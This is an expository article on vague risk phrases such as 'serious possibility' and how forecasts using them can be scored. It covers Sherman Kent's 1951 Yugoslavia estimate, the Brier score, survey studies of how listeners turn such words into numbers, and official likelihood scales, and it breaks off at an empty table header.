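# Vague risk language and the accountability of forecasters, with its use in statements about AI

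## What a forecast must contain before it can be scored

People who warn of a danger, or play one down, often use verbal risk phrases, which express how likely a bad event is without giving a number. They speak of a "serious risk", say that a disaster "may well" happen, or allow that its chance is "not zero". Intelligence officers use such phrases about wars, and the heads of artificial intelligence companies use them about their own products. Since the early 1950s, statisticians, psychologists and intelligence analysts have studied how listeners interpret these phrases and whether anyone can hold a forecaster to them.

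### The Yugoslavia estimate of 1951

On 20 March 1951 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued National Intelligence Estimate 29 (NIE-29), which assessed whether Yugoslavia would be invaded. National Intelligence Estimates give senior officials the agreed judgment of the US intelligence services. Yugoslavia was a communist state whose leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow in 1948, and the Soviet Union's allies on its border were building up their armies. The analysts could not tell what the Kremlin had decided. They concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper from later that spring, reproduces their conclusion in full.

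Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, was then a senior member of the office that produced the estimate. A few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled answering that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the question to the members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed the wording, and found that each had somewhat different odds in mind. The lowest were about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. In a later memoir, quoted in *Beacon and Warning* (Scoblic, 2018), Kent gives the same spread but says the members wrote their figures down.

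Kent was most shaken that the board's members had not understood one another. A member who thought an attack had a 20% chance and one who thought it had an 80% chance disagreed about whether to expect a war, yet both had approved the same sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered whether his colleagues had really agreed on any of them.

Without a number, it was also hard to tell how much the analysts had changed their minds. In the 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), they wrote only that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked". By March they called it "serious". In May the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) listed twelve further developments, including jet aircraft in most of the neighbouring countries and a Bulgarian tank division near the border, and concluded that these gave "added emphasis" to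 the earlier judgment. A reader who had taken "serious possibility" to mean 30% could not tell whether to raise that to 35% or to 60%. The following January the analysts called an attack in 1952 "unlikely", which may not have been a change for the board member who had meant 20% all along.

Researchers have studied both what listeners understand by a risk phrase and what it commits the speaker to, so that someone could later check whether she was right. Kent considered both. He began with the listener's understanding and went on to draw up a table that matched words to odds. He also thought estimators used expressions like "serious possibility" because these seemed to convey something definite while absolving the writer of responsibility for it.

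### Event, deadline and probability

A claim about the future must contain a defined event, a deadline and a numerical probability before anyone can score it. A claim with all three is a probability forecast. NIE-29 had a deadline, the end of 1951, and a mostly defined event, but it gave no numerical probability.

Even the event was loosely defined, since the estimate's title referred to an "invasion" and its conclusion to an "attack". Border incidents were already frequent that spring. If Bulgarian troops had crossed the border in some strength, burned a village and withdrawn, one official could have called the estimate confirmed and another premature.

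Abbot Smith, who succeeded Kent as head of the office, ran into this problem when he tried to work out how often its estimates had been right, and he gave up. His *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) gives the example of a judgment that some political leader is in serious trouble. If nothing much comes of it, nobody can establish afterwards whether he was in trouble, or whether the trouble was serious. A precise number helps but isn't enough. Suppose analysts forecast 500 Soviet missiles and the count turns out to be 510. Smith asked how many more there would have to be before the estimate was plainly wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing the rule beforehand, for instance that the forecast counts as correct if a given publication reports between 450 and 550 missiles for a given date. Settling a forecast question as "happened" or "did not happen" under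 rules fixed in advance is called resolution.

A forecast that something will happen can never be proved wrong if it has no deadline. Kent imagined a briefing officer who points to a new airfield and says that the country could lengthen the runway and "sooner or later they probably will". If the runway is still the same length ten years later, the officer can still say that the extension is coming. The probability also loses its meaning without a deadline, because the chance of almost any event grows with the time allowed for it. An event with a constant 5% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

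A forecast without a probability cannot be scored against the outcome. Smith considered the case where estimators write that an event is "possible" and it then occurs. The estimators were correct, but he was unsure that they deserved any credit for insight, since a very large number of things are possible. They would have been just as correct if the event had not occurred.

### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, a scorer can measure how far the stated probability lay from the outcome. The most familiar measure takes its name from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For an event that either happens or does not, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it in a form equivalent to

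(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster stated and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all her resolved questions is her Brier score, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0. One who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

The board's sentence would have earned very different scores under the formula, depending on the probability each person had in mind. Marten van Heuven, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Europe, notes in his introduction to the declassified estimates that the Soviet Union never used armed force against Yugoslavia. Its allies did not invade in 1951 either, so o is 0. The board member at 20% would have scored 0.04, Kent at 65% would have scored 0.42, and the member at 80% would have scored 0.64.

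Take two invented forecasters, Ingrid and Tomas, who answer the same five questions about a country, each with a deadline of 31 December.

| Event | Happened? | Ingrid's forecast | Ingrid's score | Tomas's forecast | Tomas's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government loses a confidence vote | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Largest bank fails | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Soldier dies in a border clash | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
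| Parliament passes the budget | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Main port closes for a week | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.124** | | **0.170** |

Both put four of the five events on the correct side of 50%. Tomas came closer to the outcome on those four, but his score is worse because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes a confident miss heavily. Their scores can be compared because they faced the same questions. Smith guessed that most of the judgments in his office's estimates were right, but many were so easy that a 95% success rate would have meant little. He compared such a rate to the batting average of a major league team playing amateurs on a sandlot.

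Published Brier scores use one of two scales. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) summed the squared gaps for every possible result, so a rain forecast had one term for "rain" and an equal one for "no rain". His score therefore runs from 0 to 2, and some later studies use the same scale. Halving such a score puts it on the 0 to 1 scale of the formula above.

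Brier's main concern was that a bad scoring system tempts forecasters to study the system instead of the weather and to forecast something other than what they expect, which he called "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if stating any other probability would lower her expected score.

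A little algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. She expects a score of (p − 1)² with probability q and of p² with probability 1 − q. Together these come to

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast affects only the term (p − q)², which has its minimum of zero when p equals q. If she believes 30%, then saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Saying 50% to look cautious raises it to 0.25, and saying 0% to look decisive raises it to 0.30.

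The squaring is essential. If the scorer used the plain distance between p and o, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 30% and a better score of 0.30 by saying 0%. She would gain by denying a risk she believes in, which is an especially serious fault in a system for scoring warnings.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

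### One outcome and a long series

Kent's 65% would have earned a poor score for 1951, but it may still have been a good estimate, because things with a 65% chance fail to happen about one time in three. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Smith complained that senior readers ignored this and called the estimators wholly wrong if they wrote that something would "probably" happen and it did not.

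A long series of forecasts can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. Suppose she gives each of ten events a 30% chance, and six happen. If 30% was accurate and the events were independent, six or more would happen about one time in twenty, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. If she gives 30% to a hundred such events and sixty happen, the chance of at least that many is far below one in a million, and her 30% was too low. This is why research on expert judgment, such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasters, needs large numbers of forecasts. Independence matters as much as quantity, because a hundred forecasts that all depend on whether the same war breaks out may fail together and provide little more evidence than one forecast would.

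Such a series tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. The observed frequencies were somewhat related to the stated probabilities, but he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, as another of Brier's examples shows. In a run of ten actual forecasts, it rained on three occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have given no indication of when rain was more likely. That person would score 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. The actual forecaster, who varied his probabilities with the weather, did better, scoring 0.095. The Brier score thus depends on both calibration and how well the forecaster separates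 the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not.

Forecasts of danger are harder to score than forecasts of rain, because people can act on them and prevent the danger. In April 1951 the US president announced a $29 million grant to Yugoslavia from defence-assistance funds. If support of that kind helped to deter an attack, a 65% estimate in March could have been sound even though no attack came. Smith raised the general possibility that an American policy adopted because of an estimate might prevent the event the estimators thought probable. A forecaster can try to guard against this by stating a condition, such as a 65% chance of attack if no further aid reaches Yugoslavia. But if aid does arrive, the condition is not met, so the forecast goes unscored and no one can tell from the record whether the warning was a good one.

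## How listeners turn risk words into numbers

Since the 1960s, psychologists have put versions of Kent's question to students, nurses, auditors and weather forecasters, usually by asking them to write a number beside each phrase on a list. Nearly everyone agrees on some phrases, but for others the answers vary as widely as those of the board members, who read "serious possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

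### The spread between people

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to put numbers on 41 probability words and phrases. People's answers were reasonably consistent, but opposite phrases were not symmetric around 50%. They put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than 21%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry except in phrases built on the word "chance". Most people therefore put a disaster called "unlikely" further from 50% than one called "likely".

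Two of the same researchers, Mosteller and Youtz (1990), later combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*. They proposed a rough rule that adding "very" or a negative prefix halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from certainty, so "very likely" should be 15 points from certainty, at 85%, and "unlikely" 15 points from zero, at 15%. They also found that the average for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, although the participants included students, physicians and science writers. This suggested to them that it could be useful to assign fixed numbers to the words. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

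But stable averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. Participants in the study by Reagan and colleagues put "likely" anywhere from 50% to 95%. In a survey for the *Harvard Business Review*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people how often an event described with a given phrase would happen. According to the summary in *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins 2018), 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90% for "likely" and between 20% and 80% for "real possibility". Even "always" ranged from 90% to 100%.

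The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since run a larger online quiz. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, which appeared in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median answer for each phrase and the range left after dropping the lowest and highest tenths of the answers. Some of these results are below.

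| Phrase | Middle answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

People agree about phrases at the ends of the scale and at its exact middle. They disagree most about phrases that express possibility, such as "could happen" and "realistic possibility", which are common in warnings. The ranges are approximate because more than half of the estimates were multiples of ten. Thimons also notes that the participants were mostly native English speakers, many of them highly educated, who may encounter such phrases at work more often than the general public.

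*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, each with between 11 and 683 participants, and analysed the 35 phrases that appeared in at least four of them. The average ratings rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a common vocabulary. But for 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The average of 7% for "impossible" may also match hardly anyone's understanding of the word, because nobody can answer below zero and a few careless or eccentric answers therefore pull the average up.

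### Membership functions

A single listener usually accepts a range of numbers for the same word, and a survey that asks for one number per phrase cannot show this. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured this range with membership functions. A membership function gives each probability a value from 0, if the word does not fit it at all, to 1, if the word fits it perfectly. Participants looked at pairs of spinners, each with a coloured area whose size showed a probability, and judged which of the two a word described better and by how much. The researchers used many of these comparisons to work out each person's function for each word.

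An invented listener might have this function for "possible":

| Probability | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

She thinks the word suits 30% best, suits 20% and 50% nearly as well, and only just covers 80%. The values are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Suppose someone now asks her for a single number. She could give the best fit, 30%. She could also average all the probabilities in the table, weighting each by its fit:

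(10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.8 + 30 × 1 + … + 80 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + … + 0.1) = 185 / 4.8 ≈ 39

Her answer would then be 39%, although her understanding of the word has not changed. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) assume in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that people work with the full range whenever they can and narrow it, sometimes to a single point, only when a task requires it. Answering a questionnaire and deciding whether to evacuate a town are both such tasks.

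Before the spinner task, participants in the 1986 study gave the lowest and highest probability each word could stand for. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Some of the disagreement about "possible" in the surveys may therefore come from people who have much the same range in mind but pick different points in it.

The functions also differ in shape. In an experiment that Budescu and Wallsten published in 1990, 67% of the functions for "unlikely" had a single peak, while 25% fell steadily as the probability rose. A listener whose function peaks at 15% thinks "unlikely" describes a 15% chance better than a 1% chance, while a listener whose function only falls thinks the word fits better the closer the chance is to zero. An official who calls an accident "unlikely" will probably reassure the second listener more than the first.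 Budescu and Wallsten caution that some of the falling functions may have had a peak too close to zero for any spinner in the experiment to reveal.

### Base rates

Most of these studies presented the phrases alone, which probably understates the disagreement. Ruth Beyth-Marom tested political forecasters in 1982 and found that they disagreed more about most expressions in a specific context than in isolation. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people differ in how they interpret the context as well as the word.

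Listeners interpret a risk word partly by the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox asked professional weather forecasters to interpret medical statements. The forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained, which is very common, to mean 39% on average. They took a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. Their interpretations differed this much even though their own service allowed them to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain. The paper also reports strong base-rate effects among students, at least for neutral words such as "possible" and for words that express higher probabilities.

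The number a listener assigns to a risk word partly reflects her prior opinion. If two people disagree about how dangerous something is and hear the same expert call an accident "possible", each is likely to interpret the word as a probability closer to what she already believed. This matters more for events that have never happened, because the audience has no agreed base rate to start from.

Wallsten and Budescu describe two experiments, with very different methods, in which listeners placed a forecaster's phrases closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. For example, a forecaster who calls an accident "unlikely" and means 5% may leave her audience thinking 15%. If she calls it "almost certain", they may be less sure than she is.

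Giving a number solves only part of the problem. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events felt on scales without numbers. The ratings still changed with the context. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) describe a similar experiment about the risk of catching malaria on a trip. People who believed the destination was Calcutta later remembered a higher numerical probability than people who believed it was Honolulu.

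### Severity

Listeners also tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In Weber and Hilton (1990), *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, participants estimated the probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrases, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. On average, they gave higher estimates for the more severe conditions. Severe illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones, so base rates should lower the estimates for them, which makes the effects of severity and base rates hard to separate. Weber and Hilton concluded that both mattered and that context also had strong effects that neither explained.

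Other results are mixed. Cancer patients in a study by Sutherland and colleagues (1991) responded to a phrase in much the same way whether it described the chance of death or of illness from a blood transfusion. Mullet and Rivet (1991) tested 24 French expressions in predictions about whether children would pass or fail a test, and the same phrase suggested a higher probability of passing than of failing. So listeners do not simply hear bad news as likelier than good news. But *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) again found that people read the same expression as a higher probability when the outcome was severe.

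In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. The participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-fitting probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Base rates could not explain the difference, because both conditions affected about 4% of people in France each year.

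Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that people heard "possibly" as tact. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf may be fairly sure of it and want to break the news gently. They asked each participant whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. The share who chose tact was 17% for insomnia and 60% for deafness. Those participants gave much higher probabilities than the others, at 71% for insomnia and 74% for deafness. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was uncertain both times, the more severe condition no longer got a higher probability, with averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

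This is good evidence that tact plays a part, but it doesn't quite settle the cause. The participants rated the probabilities before they answered the question about tact, so some may have decided the doctor was being tactful because they had already chosen a high number. The overall shift of eight points is also small compared with the ordinary disagreement about what "possible" means. And a public warning differs from a diagnosis, since the speaker usually has no patient's feelings to protect. But when a company says its own product could "possibly" cause harm, a listener might still suspect it of softening bad news and raise her estimate.

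### Phrases that point towards an event or away from it

Two phrases can stand for similar odds and still leave opposite impressions. In *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) credit the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun with the idea that most probability phrases are either positive or negative, apart from the number they suggest. A positive phrase draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, and a negative phrase to the possibility that it won't. Psychologists call this property directionality.

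A reader can check the direction of a phrase by putting it in a sentence, adding "because", and finishing the sentence. The natural ending to "There is some chance that the dam will fail, because…" is a reason it might fail, such as cracks in the concrete, while the natural ending to "It is unlikely that the dam will fail, because…" is a reason to think it will hold.

One phrase can sound more worrying than another even when people give it a lower number. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 officials on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Both groups most often put "some slight chance" at 10% and "unlikely" at 20%. Yet an engineer who tells a committee that there is "some slight chance" of a dam failing will probably sound more worried than a colleague who calls the failure "unlikely", the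 phrase that Wark's respondents most often gave the higher number.

This makes it risky to infer from a difference in tone that two people disagree about probability. Someone who warns of a danger and someone who dismisses it may both put its chance at 10%. Inferring a motive is equally risky because, as Teigen points out, listeners can draw such implications from a phrase whether or not the speaker intended them.

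### How language models read the same words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, so their answers give some evidence of how people use these words outside surveys. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the results with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The numbers for "possible" again varied most, averaging about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Most models also gave higher numbers to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people did.

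The trouble with "possible" thus seems to come from ordinary usage and not just from how survey participants approach a questionnaire. But the models may also have learned from the published surveys, which weakens this evidence. Petridis and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that models gave a phrase a higher number when it accompanied a statement the model treated as true. People do this too, but less strongly, and it resembles the base-rate effect.

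In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the numbers that people in the older studies had given to 115 expressions, and used them to convert language models' hedges into levels of confidence. These levels separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fitted new numbers to each model's words according to which of its answers had proved correct. This method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a word means. An analyst could do the same for a human forecaster who had called enough events "likely", once all the outcomes were known.

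### "Non-trivial", "non-zero" and the two senses of "serious"

Many warnings use phrases that the surveys left out. Neither Kucharski's 19 phrases nor the 35 that Vogel and colleagues analysed include "non-trivial", "not negligible", "non-zero", "serious" or "meaningful". Wark's list of 41 expressions has "serious possibility" but none of the other four. We therefore have to infer how listeners read those four from how they read similar phrases.

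"Non-zero", "not negligible" and "non-trivial" commit a speaker only to a probability above some floor, which she usually leaves unstated. Taken literally, "non-zero" fits a chance of one in a million as well as it fits 90%. A listener will normally guess that the chance is well below 90%, because a speaker who believed 90% would have chosen a stronger word, but that still leaves a huge range. The rule that Mosteller and Youtz proposed for negatives doesn't help narrow it, because if "negligible" means 1%, the rule puts "not negligible" at 99.5%, which nobody would intend.

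The lowest probability that a careful speaker can call "not negligible" also falls as the outcome gets worse. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is negligible to someone planning a picnic, but a passenger would not call the same chance of a plane crash negligible. If the severity effect extends to such phrases, listeners hear a higher probability as the outcome gets worse, so the gap between what the speaker means and what the audience hears would be widest for catastrophes.

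Understatement also makes risk phrases harder to interpret. English speakers say "not bad" when they mean good, and an engineer who calls a problem "non-trivial" usually means it is hard. One listener may take "a non-trivial chance" to mean at least 1%, while another takes it as a dry way of saying 30%. The phrase is also positive in direction, which means it leads a listener to think about how the event could happen. "A non-trivial chance of collapse" and "collapse is highly unlikely" could both describe a 5% chance.

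"Meaningful" raises a similar problem. The nearest phrases Wark measured were "significant portion" and "substantial portion". Respondents most often put these at 20% to 50%, although about a third refused to give a figure. These phrases describe shares of a whole, not probabilities, but if listeners interpret "a meaningful chance" the same way, they will think of something like 20% to 50%. The speaker may mean only that the chance is large enough to affect a decision, which for a grave outcome might be 1%.

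Wark did get direct answers for "serious possibility". Analysts most often answered 60%, but their answers had two peaks, and only 49% were within ten points of that figure. Policy officers most often answered 70%, and 55% of their answers were within ten points of it. Wark gives the significant range of answers as 25% to 95%. Answers for "may well", which appeared in only one sentence, were no more consistent. Analysts most often answered 70% and policy officers 65%, with fewer than half of either group close to those figures. However, the sentence was long and convoluted, and Wark admitted that such sentences could have confused people.

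These figures do not carry over to "serious risk", because a "risk" can be either the chance of harm or the harm itself, so "serious" can mean either likely or grave. A football manager who sees a "serious risk" of losing his job means that he is fairly likely to lose it. In a leaflet that lists a severe allergic reaction among the "serious risks" of a vaccine, the word refers to how grave the reaction would be, even though it is very rare. In "serious possibility", the adjective can hardly describe harm, since a possibility is not in itself harmful. But a "serious risk" of a nuclear accident could mean that an accident is likely or that it would be terrible. A speaker who means the first might put the chance at 60%, and one who means the second might put it at one in ten thousand.

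The severity effect may further blur the two senses of "serious", because a listener who correctly understands that the outcome would be grave may also come to think it more likely. A listener who can question the speaker, rather than only read her published statement, can ask whether she would withdraw the word if the probability turned out to be a tenth of what she had thought. She probably would if she had meant "likely", but not if she had meant "grave".

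## Official scales that tie words to numbers

Readers of an official report can seldom ask its authors what "serious" meant. The organisation publishing it can instead define each word in advance and print the definitions. Kent tried this at the CIA after the Yugoslavia estimate, and the US and British governments and the United Nations' climate panel now do it routinely.

### Kent's table

Kent worked on the problem with Maxwell Foster, a lawyer who also sat on the Board of National Estimates. They started with 11 words and phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability, and attached odds to each. Kent quickly decided that this was folly, because the evidence behind most estimates was too inexact for 11 levels and readers would not have picked up such fine distinctions from the words. The two men then started from the odds instead and settled on five levels.

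| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

This table has no phrase for a 15% chance, because "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. But Kent meant the figures as rough guides, and he accepted several synonyms for most of the phrases. He also noticed a problem that changing the figures could not solve. Analysts who see a 30% chance of something important would have to call it "improbable" or "unlikely", which would probably sound much more negative than they intend.

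Kent kept "possible" separate from the five levels. He reserved it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds analysts could not estimate, hoping that officials would then prepare for them. His firmest rule was that nobody should modify the word, because an analyst who writes "possible" is admitting that she cannot give odds, and an adjective such as "serious" or "remote" suggests odds. The rule also covered synonyms, so analysts could not write "might well" or "could well".

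Under this rule, the board could not have called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Its members would have had to write "possible" with no modifier or pick one of the five levels. Since their private odds ran from 20% to 80%, trying to pick a level would probably have exposed their disagreement before they issued the estimate.

### Poets and mathematicians

Some of Kent's colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Many others laughed at it. He took the opponents he called "poets" most seriously. He meant the name as a mild insult, and called his own side the "mathematicians".

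The poets had a reasonable case. Analysts often have to write about matters, such as a foreign leader's state of mind, on which the evidence is too thin to support even "probably". Kent's example was the statement that the Soviet leader Khrushchev "may well" have had a certain idea in the back of his mind. "Probably" would claim too much, while "may" would lose a shade of meaning the writer wanted. Kent thought the "well" let the writer suggest odds without stating them. When he accused the poets of fudging, they invited him to try writing without it. One of them told him that his artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision.

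Their best argument was that probably as many poets read estimates as wrote them, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose her words. A writer who tried to be precise might fail to get her meaning across, even where a general impression might have got through. Kent admitted this was true but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

Kent also had practical difficulties. The director of the CIA chaired the committee that approved each estimate, and nobody was going to tell him that a phrase he had just written was not allowed. Even the mathematicians disagreed among themselves. The specialists who interpreted aerial photographs called a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives, where Kent would have said "probable". By 1964 Kent had given up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

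Wark's survey tested whether estimative expressions already had agreed meanings. It was published in the fall of 1964, in the same issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* as Kent's essay. Analysts from the State Department, the Defense Intelligence Agency and five CIA offices answered the survey, and policy officials answered a shorter version. Wark counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Sixteen of his 41 expressions passed, including "almost certainly", "probably" and "unlikely". Seventeen did not, including "serious possibility", for which only about half of each group's answers fell within that range. For the remaining eight, at least a fifth of respondents declined to give any number.

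The results favoured Kent, since people mostly agreed about the words in his table and disagreed about the phrase he most wanted to ban. They also disagreed about "possibly", but Wark recorded any answer that covered a range as its midpoint, so a respondent who followed Kent and marked everything from 10% to 90% would have counted as answering 50%. Some of the findings supported the poets. Even an agreed phrase covered a range of up to 20 percentage points, some offices differed from the rest, and Wark suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the questionnaire.

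### The scales now in use

In *War and Chance* (2019), a review of a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, a CIA officer using the pen name Heard argues that the poets prevailed for the rest of the century. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2001 terrorist attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes then prompted Congress to require, in 2004, that intelligence reports be checked for how well they express uncertainty. A 2007 directive put this requirement into effect. In 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards*, usually known as ICD 203. ICD 203 requires analysts who express a likelihood to choose from a fixed list of terms, each tied to a range of percentages.

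The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) gives the version below, which the panel's guidelines recommended for its 2007 report. The report itself used "more likely than not", meaning over 50%, instead of "about as likely as not".

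| US standard (ICD 203) | UK probability yardstick | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
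| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A 40% chance is "unlikely" for an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" for a British one and "about as likely as not" for a climate scientist. The ranges also fit together differently. Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so a 20% chance could be "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and none includes exactly 50%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

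"Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against modifying the word, and the British definition also differs from ordinary usage. The middle answer in Kucharski's quiz was 60%, which is outside the official range, even though the government used academic research to match its terms as closely as it could to an average reader's understanding. Kucharski's participants saw the phrase without context, which may explain part of the difference.

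According to the British guidance, analysts use words instead of numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. The British and American governments also have analysts report separately how sound the evidence is, usually as low, moderate or high confidence. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse them. If an analyst wrote "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", a hurried official might think the chance of attack was close to zero, when "unlikely" can mean a chance as high as 45%.

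### How readers use a scale

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether a scale changes what readers understand. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no help. Another was shown the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range printed in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

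Access to the table helped surprisingly little. Excluding "more likely than not", only 6% of the ranges people gave without help lay wholly within the official ones, and the table raised this to about 14%. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range to 41%, from 53% in the groups with no numbers in the text. It also moved the typical reading in the right direction for all four main terms.

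| Term | Official range | Middle estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Middle estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
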